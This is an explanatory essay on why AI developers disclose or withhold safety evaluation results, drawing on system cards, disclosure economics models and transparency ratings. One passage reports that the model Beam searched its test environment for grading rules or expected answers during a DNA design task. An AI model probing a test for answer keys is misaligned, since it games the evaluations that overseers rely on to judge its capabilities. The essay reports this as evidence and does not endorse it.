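# Incentives for AI developers to disclose safety evaluation results, and how disclosure metrics are gamed

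## What developers disclose about safety evaluations

Before releasing an AI model, many developers run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something harmful, such as help a person make a biological weapon, or whether it tends to do harmful things on its own. Developers then choose how much of what they found to publish. Laws have begun to limit that choice but still leave much of it to developers.

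People outside an AI company want its safety evaluation results because they have few other ways to tell whether the company tested its safety claims seriously. Rating organisations, governments and customers have therefore tried to reward openness, which requires measuring it. A developer that benefits from a high openness score then has a reason to raise it in the easiest way available, which may not tell readers anything more about safety. How easily this can happen depends on what a safety evaluation produces and how much of that the developer leaves out when reporting it.

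### One test, from questions to verdict

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical methods for laboratory work with viruses and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company ran the test on Beam, its first open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run).

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. The full set has 279 questions, but 172 need images, so Reflection AI used the other 107. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Guessing rarely works, since four statements allow 15 possible selections and ten allow 1,023. Reflection AI ran Beam on the 107 questions three times, without tools or worked examples, and pooled the attempts.

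Small decisions affect the score. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the grading software treated their answers as missing until Reflection AI removed the sign.

Reflection AI reported that its model Beam answered 52% of the text-only questions on a biology test correctly, while human experts had scored 21.1% on the same kind of questions. It noted that Beam had tied for third among 13 open models, and that the test covers knowledge and cannot show whether anyone would succeed in a real laboratory. Based on this and several other biology tests, it rated Beam's biological-weapons risk "Limited".

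A reader who saw only the "Limited" rating would probably not guess that Beam had more than doubled the experts' score. Beam could score that high and still be rated "Limited" because Reflection AI's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and how it judges them, bases the rating on a comparison with similar open models already in circulation. One of those, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%. Readers can reasonably question whether this is the right comparison, but only because the company published the scores.

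### System cards, elicitation and mitigation

Developers usually publish safety evaluation results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and reports its properties and test results. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the older model card to a 2018 proposal and credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that describing the model alone is not enough because risk arises in the whole product. In practice, the terms are not clearly separated, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) treats "model card", "system card" and "safety card" as interchangeable.

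Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, including the prompts, tools, time limit and number of tries they give it. If testers make little effort, a capable model looks weak. Reflection AI ran Beam at its highest reasoning setting, and for a DNA fragment design task it also supplied programming tools and up to two and a half hours per attempt. Beam passed 82.1% of its completed attempts at that task and solved all ten target sequences at least once in three tries. A developer could therefore accurately report either 82% or 100%, depending on whether it counted attempts passed or sequences solved.

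Readers also need to know whether the model was tested with its safeguards on. Post-mitigation results come from a model with safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters on inputs and outputs, and indicate what an ordinary user will get. Pre-mitigation results come from the model before the developer adds these safeguards. They indicate what a user could get by breaking the safeguards or, with an open-weight model, by training them away.

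Refusals can lower a capability score. On a different biology test, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.8% when Reflection AI excluded the refusals. The gap could be larger elsewhere. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, most companies report only pre-mitigation or only post-mitigation results. Its case study of OpenAI's GPT-4o used both kinds of test and found high dangerous capability and high compliance with harmful requests, which together are more worrying than either alone.

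### The same result, written four ways

Suppose an invented developer has given an invented model a virology test much like the one above. Its shortest possible report would be this:

> We tested the model for biological risk and found no significant uplift.

Uplift is how much better people perform with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. The sentence is literally true even if nobody ran a study that could have found uplift, such as a trial in which some people had the model and others did not. A reader will naturally picture such a trial, but can infer only that the company tested something and was not alarmed.

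> On a 150-question test of laboratory virology, the model scored 31%. Human experts averaged 34%.

The reader now knows that the evidence is a written test and that the model came close to the experts, but not whether 31% is the best the model can do or how hard the format was. The format can hide differences between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes how OpenAI ran an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test as ordinary multiple choice, with one right answer per question. Its new model o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in the harder select-all-that-apply format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

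> We tested the release version with its safeguards on. The model had to select every correct statement and no others. Across three runs, it was right in 140 of 450 attempts (31%; 95% confidence interval 24% to 39%). We counted its 90 refusals as wrong. The 24 experts, each answering questions in their own field, averaged 34%.

A reader of this version can see that the confidence interval, which allows for luck in the choice of questions, includes the experts' 34%, so the test has not shown that the model is worse than the experts. Excluding the 90 refusals, the model was right in 140 of 360 attempts, or 39%. That figure is rough, because the refused questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, but it gives the reader good reason to suspect that the 31% score understates what the model knows.

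> We also tested a copy without refusal training or filters, and it scored 43% (35% to 51%). Before testing, we wrote down that if a copy without safeguards scored above the expert average, we could not rule out meaningful help to a novice. The appendix gives the exact model versions, prompts, settings, time limits, grading code, all scores and one sample question. A national testing institute holds the full question set and confirms our description of it.

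An outsider with access to the same model versions and questions could repeat this test and check the result. McCaslin and colleagues point out that even a very detailed report may not permit replication if it involves private models. They also recommend the arrangement in the last line, where an independent body sees the sensitive details and publicly vouches for them. By this point the developer's opening sentence is hard to defend, because under its own rule the developer cannot rule out meaningful help. All four versions describe the same test, and none contains a false statement.

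Real reports have tended to fall in the middle of this range. Reed and colleagues chose three system cards from spring 2025, partly for their detail, and scored them against a checklist of what a reader needs. Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro met, at least in part, no more than 5 of 19 applicable items for any single test. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23, and OpenAI's card for o3 met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. None of the three included the full elicitation procedure, a sample question, or a concrete result that would have overturned the developer's conclusion. These cards are more than a year old, and practice may have changed. For instance, Reflection AI's account of its virology test comes close to the third version above, though it counts refusals as wrong answers without reporting how many there were.

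### Who receives what

Developers disclose safety evaluations to the public in a system card, if they publish one. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found the technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while categories critical to safety often appeared in fewer than half. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on child sexual abuse material, looked for the cards of 14 widely used image and video generators and found none for several, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine.

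Developers often give governments early access to the model itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reported in *Başlıca şirketler ABD'ye yapay zeka modelleri için test erişimi sağlayacak*. Officials can therefore produce their own pre-mitigation results. Governments need not share much of this with anyone else. The White House has asked developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, under a framework whose details it does not plan to publish, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

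Customers seem mostly to get what the public gets, plus a licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, but the cards varied widely in quality, and the licences often omitted safety entirely. These findings cover only people who download models for free. A bank negotiating a large contract may well get more, but probably under a confidentiality clause, which makes it hard to count how often this happens. Unlike the public, customers build the model into a larger system, so a score for the model alone gives them only part of the information they need.

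Contracted evaluators are outside organisations that test a model by arrangement with its developer. For a few weeks they have more access to the model than any customer does, and they publish on agreed terms. In a survey of developers, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a think-tank, listed several kinds of access, from the ordinary interface with its filters on to a "helpful-only" model that has had no training to refuse. One company said it had given evaluators access to a helpful-only model, for more than five weeks at the longest, and that they could publish their findings "after company review or possible redaction". Another option on the survey form was publication without company approval once the model was out. Under the first arrangement, a developer reviews the findings of the people best placed to contradict it before they can publish.

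### Disclosure and safety

How much a developer discloses is separate from how safe its model is. Reflection AI reported that Beam ranked first among 13 models, with 61%, on a test about human pathogens that biosecurity experts had selected for their potential use as weapons. It also reported that during the DNA design task, Beam was one of the two models that searched the test environment most actively for files that might contain grading rules or expected answers, though none of the searches found anything useful. A more secretive company with the same model could have looked better by omitting both findings, without the model being any less dangerous.

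A developer may also test carefully, build good safeguards and publish nothing. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* warns that a missing document in its own audit does not imply missing safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues say that their checklist grades the reporting of an evaluation and not its quality, so a developer could report a weak test perfectly. Public indices often combine disclosure, safeguards and test quality. One such index counts information sharing as one of six categories. Its best grade this July was Anthropic's C+, as The Straits Times reported in *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.

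What silence does is leave outsiders unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

### A count of Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a count of safety disclosures for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The developers were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports that 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result that the researchers could match to that specific model, and only nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the newspaper does not explain the remaining 13.

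The count depends heavily on the definition of disclosure. SemiAnalysis counted specific results for a named model, on topics such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards), privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, as Arab48 noted in *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). That statement does not count, which seems right, since it is even less informative than "no significant uplift found".

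Another rule lowers the percentage. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis did not extend a flagship model's result to its smaller or modified versions, and its 857 releases include 116 research models alongside 741 products. A company that reports fully on one flagship and then ships nine variants without separate results scores 10%. The rule is defensible because a variant can behave differently from its parent, but the 3.6% is a share of all releases, not of important models. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, because companies name and divide their versions differently. Two of its other findings depend less on how variants are counted. Of the 31 results, 22 were not available at launch, when people were deciding whether to use the model. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests spanning cyberattacks,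 biology and loss of control.

SemiAnalysis acknowledged that there may be private tests behind many of the blanks. There are certainly some tests that the count would miss. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025 and placed nine of them in its medium-risk category, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rumour that DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before each release without mentioning it. The post attributes this to a single anonymous source, so it deserves little weight.

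SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards for some of their major models, but that is a much easier standard than publishing one for every release since 2021. The nearest American comparison is in the American Security Project's *ASP AI Imperative 2030 Report Reveals Divide Between US and China*, which found that roughly 80% of leading US AI companies publish information on emerging risks, while none of the top 15 Chinese firms publish equivalent reports. That study counted companies rather than releases, and it covered reports of threats that companies had discovered in their products, not test results. It suggests that American firms are more open, but it doesn't provide an American counterpart to the 3.6% figure. A count under the same rules would have to include every small variant and the image and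 video generators that have no card.

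## Why a developer discloses or stays silent

Most of the Chinese releases that SemiAnalysis counted came with no safety disclosure, and the more open American companies also leave a lot out. A well-known argument in economics predicts that sellers will almost always disclose quality, even when no law requires it, because buyers assume that a silent seller's quality is terrible. The argument depends on several assumptions about buyers and sellers, and most of AI developers' reasons for silence arise where those assumptions fail.

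### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the idea with boxes of apples. A box holds anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and the buyer doesn't, and the seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because with seven apples he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller expects buyers to reason this way, so he gives the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again and so has the most to gain from misleading him.

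The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose AI models range in safety from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with every value equally common, and customers pay in proportion to how safe they think a model is. If no developer publishes its evaluation results, customers assume the average, 0.5. Every developer above 0.5 then earns more by publishing. Once those developers publish, the average among the rest falls to 0.25, so developers between 0.25 and 0.5 also gain by publishing. The average then falls to 0.125, and the process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing.

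Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about his product. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by revealing everything.

For this to work, publishing must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to check what the seller tells them. They must also know that the seller has the information, and draw the right conclusion when he withholds it. Finally, they must care about the quality in question, which is safe to assume for apples but not for AI safety.

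### Checking the claim, and caring about it

Grossman contrasts a diamond's easily confirmed weight with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. Safety evaluation results fall in between. Reflection AI's virology score is a definite number, but outsiders can't easily confirm it. "No significant uplift" is much closer to the doctor's claim. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, suggest having an independent body vouch for the results, much as McCaslin and colleagues do.

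Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can verify both the data and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer may run dozens of tests, but outsiders usually can't tell how many, so they can't check that it has reported them all. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of many observations, and finds that the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

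Suppose a developer runs 20 tests whose scores are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. If it reports only its three best scores, they will average about 0.9. If it had run only three tests and reported them all, they would average about 0.5. Unless readers know how many tests the developer ran, they can't tell how much to discount a reported 0.9, even though every reported score is true and checkable.

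Market pressure to disclose also depends on whether buyers care about the risk. A company that buys a coding assistant loses little if the same model helps a stranger grow a dangerous virus. The people at risk are mostly not party to the sale, so the price may barely fall even if the customer correctly guesses that the withheld result was alarming. Unravelling should work better for faults that hurt the customer directly, such as a tendency to delete files or leak private data. Commercial pressure to disclose the catastrophic risks that safety evaluations often address seems weak, unless customers have moral concerns about those risks or fear being associated with a disaster.

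### When nobody knows whether the developer tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information whose release would affect their firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has the information. Smith works through this version of the model in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes. A manager who knows nothing can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one who knows nothing.

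Suppose there are 120 developers, with safety spread evenly from 0 to 1 as before. Three-quarters of them (90) hold test results and the other 30 don't, and customers can't tell which are which. If every developer with a result below 1/3 keeps quiet, 30 of the 90 withhold their results and the other 60 publish.

The silent group now has 60 developers. Thirty have no results, and their models have an average safety of 1/2. The other 30 are hiding results between 0 and 1/3, which average 1/6. The average for the whole group is 1/3, so customers will pay that much for a model whose developer says nothing. A developer with a result of 0.30 does better by staying silent, one with 0.40 does better by publishing, and one at 1/3 is indifferent. No developer would gain by switching, so unravelling stops with half of all developers silent.

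To get the general rule, let p be the chance that a developer holds results and t the threshold below which it stays silent. The silent group consists of a share 1 − p with no results, averaging 1/2, and a share pt with bad results, averaging t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so t has to equal the average safety of the silent group:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

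Multiplying both sides by the bottom of the fraction and collecting terms gives

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution of that equation is

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

At p = 0.75, √(1 − p) is 1/2 and t is 1/3. If we substitute the formula for t into the share of developers who stay silent, (1 − p) + pt, it simplifies to √(1 − p).

| Chance that a developer holds results (p) | Threshold (t) | All silent developers | Silent because they have no results | Silent because they are hiding results |
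|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 50% | 21% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 1% | 9% |

As p nears 1, the threshold falls to zero and the model approaches Grossman's, but slowly. When only 1% of developers lack results, 10% still stay silent, and 90% of those silent developers are hiding bad results. More testing can also increase concealment. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the share of developers hiding bad results rises from 21% to 25%, because more of them have bad results to hide.

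How far this applies to AI depends on the company and the test. OpenAI and Anthropic openly run safety evaluations, but a customer may not know whether they ran a particular test in a particular way. For instance, a reader who sees only a post-mitigation score can't tell whether a pre-mitigation one exists. Outsiders have little more than a rumour about DeepSeek's dangerous-capability tests.

The formula can also be worked backwards, from the share of releases that are silent to the share for which developers hold results. If 813 of the 857 Chinese releases are silent and uncertainty about testing is the only reason, developers hold results for only about one release in ten. That is possible for minor variants and research models, but harder to believe for the flagship models of China's largest technology companies, where silence probably has another cause as well.

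Outsiders could make it harder for a developer to hide bad results just by learning which tests it ran. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* (1999) includes a version of the model in which each investor has some chance of finding out whether a firm holds information. The higher that chance, the worse a result has to be before the firm withholds it. By the same logic, a public list of completed evaluations would make each missing score look suspicious.

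### When publishing costs something

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, everyone still knows that the firm has the information, but disclosing it is costly. Smith explains that this cost could be the expense of producing and verifying a report, or the harm done when competitors read it. The firm now publishes only if the gain from disclosing its news rather than staying silent exceeds the cost.

In the running example, suppose every developer has results and publishing costs c. If all developers below a threshold t stay silent, their average is t/2. A developer at the threshold gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and setting the two equal gives t = 2c. A cost of 0.1, a tenth of what the safest possible model is worth, keeps the bottom fifth of developers silent. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

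Buyers know that every developer in the silent fifth has something to hide, but these developers still do better by staying silent. A developer at 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after paying to publish, and gets 0.10 for saying nothing. Disclosure also doesn't change what buyers pay on average, because the better developers gain what the worse ones lose. The cost of publishing is therefore a loss to developers as a group, and Smith notes that a firm would rather commit in advance never to disclose. Developers could be better off if they all said little, though each one with good news would be tempted to disclose it.

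Smith suggests Verrecchia's model for cases where managers plainly hold the information, and Dye's for cases where outsiders can't tell. Verrecchia's model mostly fits the large AI developers on the broad question of whether they test, because outsiders know that they do. Typing a score into a system card takes almost no effort, so the burden of disclosure comes mainly from the time needed to prepare a result for outsiders and the trouble it may cause once they have it.

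Grossman himself warned that his result fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat its policy implications "with extreme caution".

### How people read silence

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people assume the worst when information is withheld. They had pairs of people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected receivers to interpret silence more generously withheld more.

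Suppose, in the running example, that every developer has results and publishing is free, but half of all customers take silence to mean an average model and value it at 0.5. The other half reason correctly and value a silent developer at t/2. If the developer's income depends on the average of the two valuations, the threshold settles at 1/3. A third of developers then stay silent, even though publishing costs nothing and customers know that every developer has tested.

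Customers for AI models get little feedback that would teach them to be suspicious. Someone who reads a vague system card and buys access may never learn what the missing score was, whereas a player in a laboratory game at least knows that the sender has information. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, study a monopolist with some customers who don't know that a possible harm exists, and find that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of these customers grows. Similarly, a customer who has never heard of elicitation will not wonder why a system card leaves it out. Governments and specialist evaluators know much better what to look for, so silence should be less likely to satisfy them, although some of them can get the results in other ways.

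Managers also forecast poor earnings more often than voluntary disclosure models predict, according to research Smith cites. He offers a few explanations, including that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for staying quiet. Reflection AI's decision to publish Beam's worrying pathogen result makes more sense as a way to get readers to believe its next report than as an attempt to make Beam look safe.

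### A duty to publish, and the choice not to test

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find is meant to stop them from withholding bad results, but a developer can also comply by having no results to publish. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes this point about sellers, who can avoid liability under a duty to disclose either by disclosing whatever information they receive or by never acquiring any.

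The running example shows why the second route is tempting. In the case where three-quarters of developers hold results and silence is worth 1/3, a developer that tests has a two-in-three chance of a result above 1/3. It publishes any such result, and these average 2/3. Otherwise it stays silent and gets 1/3. Its expected income is 5/9, compared with 1/3 if it never tests, so it would pay up to 2/9, or about 0.22, for a test whose result it is free to withhold.

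Now suppose developers have a perfectly enforced duty to publish every test result, good or bad. A developer that tests will publish results that average 1/2. A developer that doesn't test has nothing to publish, and its customers no longer suspect it of hiding a result, so they also value its model at 1/2. Testing therefore gains the developer nothing, and it will skip the test if it costs anything.

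Polinsky and Shavell analyse a fuller version, in which a firm that learns its product's risk can adjust its price. Testing is therefore still worth something to a firm that must disclose the results, but less than to one that may stay silent, so a duty to disclose reduces testing. They find that either rule can be better for society, because a duty reveals bad results that firms already hold, while freedom to stay silent leads to more testing and so to more published good results. They note that in 1985 Matthews and Postlewaite examined the case where acquiring information is free.

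Less testing is not always a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise a thing's value from mere advance knowledge of that value. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose it is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* adds that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the best outcome if owners know more than buyers even before investigating. AI developers are in that position because they know a great deal about how they trained a model before anyone evaluates its safety.

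A safety evaluation can raise a model's value, because the developer can use the result to fix the model or strengthen its safeguards. My running example leaves out this reason to test, since no developer in it can improve its score. A large AI company required to publish its results would probably keep testing. But it might well cut back, without outsiders knowing, on the expensive extra tests that are most likely to produce alarming numbers, such as trials with human volunteers or long attempts to bring out a model's full ability with the safeguards removed.

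Polinsky and Shavell observe that if a government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, the problem would disappear and the government should simply require disclosure. A developer that must test can't claim not to know the results. But regulators have to specify how thorough the testing must be, and existing rules for other products leave gaps. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider or for how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but needn't check whether the smoke is toxic.

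AI leaves developers much more room to weaken a required test. A law that only requires a developer to test for biological risk lets it choose an easy test, a short time limit and a version of the model that refuses half the questions. A duty to test prevents this only if it covers the tests that matter, sets a minimum level of effort, and lets someone check that the developer met it. If a government institute runs the tests itself, the developer no longer makes these choices, at least for the risks the institute has the staff to examine.

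Liability can change the incentives too. If a firm must compensate customers for all harm regardless of how careful it was, Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules become equivalent, because customers no longer need to worry about the risk. Their model assumes that the victims are customers who receive full compensation, so the result is less reassuring for an AI-assisted attack that harms strangers and causes more damage than the developer can pay for.

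### What developers stand to gain and lose

Developers usually disclose to build a reputation for safety. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argue in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that companies with a better reputation for safety will probably find it easier to attract talented staff and customers, and may suffer less if someone misuses their model. In the surveys they cite, majorities worried about AI risks and supported safety work, but the surveys do not show that anybody chose an employer or a supplier because of a published evaluation. Public ratings are meant to increase the reward for openness by making it visible to customers and recruits.

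*On closed-door AI safety research*, a post that draws on public sources and conversations with current and former staff, adds that safety and reliability matter especially to corporate customers. The author notes that this can also encourage secrecy, because a company that hopes to be the only safe one has a reason to keep its methods to itself. Companies more often have the opposite incentive with test results, since a good score can't attract customers until the company publishes it.

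Both works contain some of the more direct evidence on AI developers' motives, but they deal mainly with safety research papers, which a company may handle differently from test results. The post also expresses much more confidence that companies keep some research private than about why they do.

The evidence on rivals is fairly strong by that standard. According to the post, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models, including on safety. The post also describes interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues with people in the driverless-car industry, who saw crash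 data as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share it.

Smith points out that a firm has less to fear from publishing good news that would discourage its competitors than good news that would help them. A score showing that safeguards held up mostly makes the developer look good, while a full account of how the safeguards work is useful to everyone else. Competition is therefore a better excuse for withholding methods than results. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information on threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. That may help the companies learn from one another, but customers and the public don't see what they share.

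Companies worry about bad publicity even when disclosure would teach competitors nothing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on a few projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher there said that getting approval to describe a problem was much harder without a solution attached. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, disagreed, saying that the company publishes most of its work relevant to existential risk, though he allowed that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. These are a few personal accounts, and they conflict, but a dangerous-capability score released without a fix is the kind of unsolved problem the policy researcher described.

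The risk of litigation can encourage or discourage disclosure. A company that hid a known danger may have to defend that decision in court, and Polinsky and Shavell point to cases over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco in which nondisclosure was an issue. But a published result is also a record that the company knew about the danger. So far, this argument is based on other industries rather than AI, and a cautious lawyer could use it to recommend either more disclosure or less testing.

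In some cases, a better reason for silence is that the information itself is dangerous. Delaney and colleagues note that publishing certain work on defences could teach attackers how to defeat them, and *On closed-door AI safety research* makes the same case for withholding successful methods of breaking a released model's safeguards. This danger justifies withholding virology questions, working attack prompts and laboratory details, but seldom the score, the number of attempts or whether the safeguards were on. Reflection AI published or could have published all three without showing anyone how to cause harm.

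Developers sometimes stay silent because they lack staff time. A lead researcher at Anthropic told the post's author that researchers there were generally free to publish, but that teams weighed how useful the work would be against the effort of writing it up. Another had said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The author thinks ordinary reasons, such as the time publishing takes and the small size of many advances, probably explain most unpublished safety research. Evaluation results should take less writing than a paper because the developer already has the numbers, but making internal test logs understandable to outsiders still takes days of work from people who are usually busy with the next release.

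## Public ratings of AI developers

A developer that leaves a result out of a system card often loses nothing, because few readers notice the omission. Organisations that rate AI developers try to make such omissions visible by asking every company the same questions, giving little or no credit for missing answers and publishing the scores side by side. In Milgrom's model, a sceptical buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. Published scores let buyers do something similar even if they would never have thought to ask about elicitation.

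The score matters to a developer only if somebody acts on it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, hope that journalists, customers, investors and policymakers will. Journalists can publicize a ranking. When Mistral came last in a rating in July 2026, AFP asked the company for comment, The Straits Times reported. Customers choosing a supplier can compare two scores more easily than two long system cards. Investors have reason to care if a low score foreshadows lost contracts, lawsuits or stricter rules, and engineers with several job offers may prefer the employer with the better reputation for safety.

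The clearest evidence of the ratings' influence so far comes from the press and policymakers. Journalists covered the first Transparency Index in 2023, and Wan and colleagues say that it contributed to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress. It is harder to observe whether a customer or a recruit ever acted on a score. Most people also hear of a rating second-hand, and details get misreported. AFP's list of the Chinese companies in the July rating put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, but the rating's own table puts Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth.

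### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products run on. Since October 2023, a group of researchers, mostly at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, has scored developers of these models on 100 indicators. Each indicator is worth one point and comes with notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release.

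Only ten of the 100 points belong to the sections on risks and safeguards. These points reflect some of the differences between a full report and a thin one. A developer earns one point for testing its model's risks and publishing the results by the time of release, and another for publishing the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests. Of the four invented virology reports described earlier, the one with the full appendix could earn the second point, unlike the one with a bare score. Developers also earn points for naming the outside groups that tested the model and for showing how well the safeguards work. But a developer could earn none of these ten points and still score 90, so the total is a poor guide to how much a company has published about its safety tests.

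For the first edition, the researchers gathered public information on ten companies and scored it. They sent each company its scores and let it rebut them before publishing. In 2024 they asked the companies to write reports themselves, which could disclose facts that had never been public. Fourteen companies took part, and the researchers spent several months discussing the answers with employees at many of them. In 2025 they contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports. The researchers compiled the evidence on another six, using an AI agent to help with the search and checking its findings by hand.

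| Edition | Companies scored | Who compiled the evidence | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six | 41 | 95 |

Individual scores in 2025 varied widely around the mean. IBM scored 95, including points on six indicators for which no other company disclosed enough to earn credit, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies that wrote their own reports and kept updating them in discussion with the researchers scored considerably higher than the rest, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend a good deal on a company's effort. Some of that effort goes into disclosing new facts to the public, but some may only keep the researchers from overlooking facts the company had already published.

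### The fall in 2025

Much of the drop from 58 to 41 can't be read as a retreat into secrecy, because the researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025. They still describe the drop as a reversal of the previous year's progress. They added new topics and, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several existing indicators harder to satisfy so that the answers would be useful. A company could therefore repeat a 2024 answer word for word and lose the point it had earned.

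The researchers also scored a different set of companies. DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14) were new. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for about eight points of the 17-point drop. That 49 still isn't directly comparable with the 2024 mean of 58, which included five companies that the researchers didn't score again.

Comparing each company with its own earlier score removes this problem, but not the effect of the changed indicators. Seven of the nine returning companies scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than ten each. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, scored significantly higher. The new indicators may have lowered some companies' scores more than others', but they are unlikely to be the only reason Mistral lost 37 points and Amazon two. Mistral's score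 may also have fallen because it wrote its own report in 2024 and left the researchers to compile one in 2025, though Anthropic did the same and lost only five points.

A few of the changes are clear declines in disclosure, regardless of changes to the indicators. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and it estimated the carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes. In 2025 it disclosed none of the three, although the indicators on computing had stayed largely the same, and it still had one of the three highest scores.

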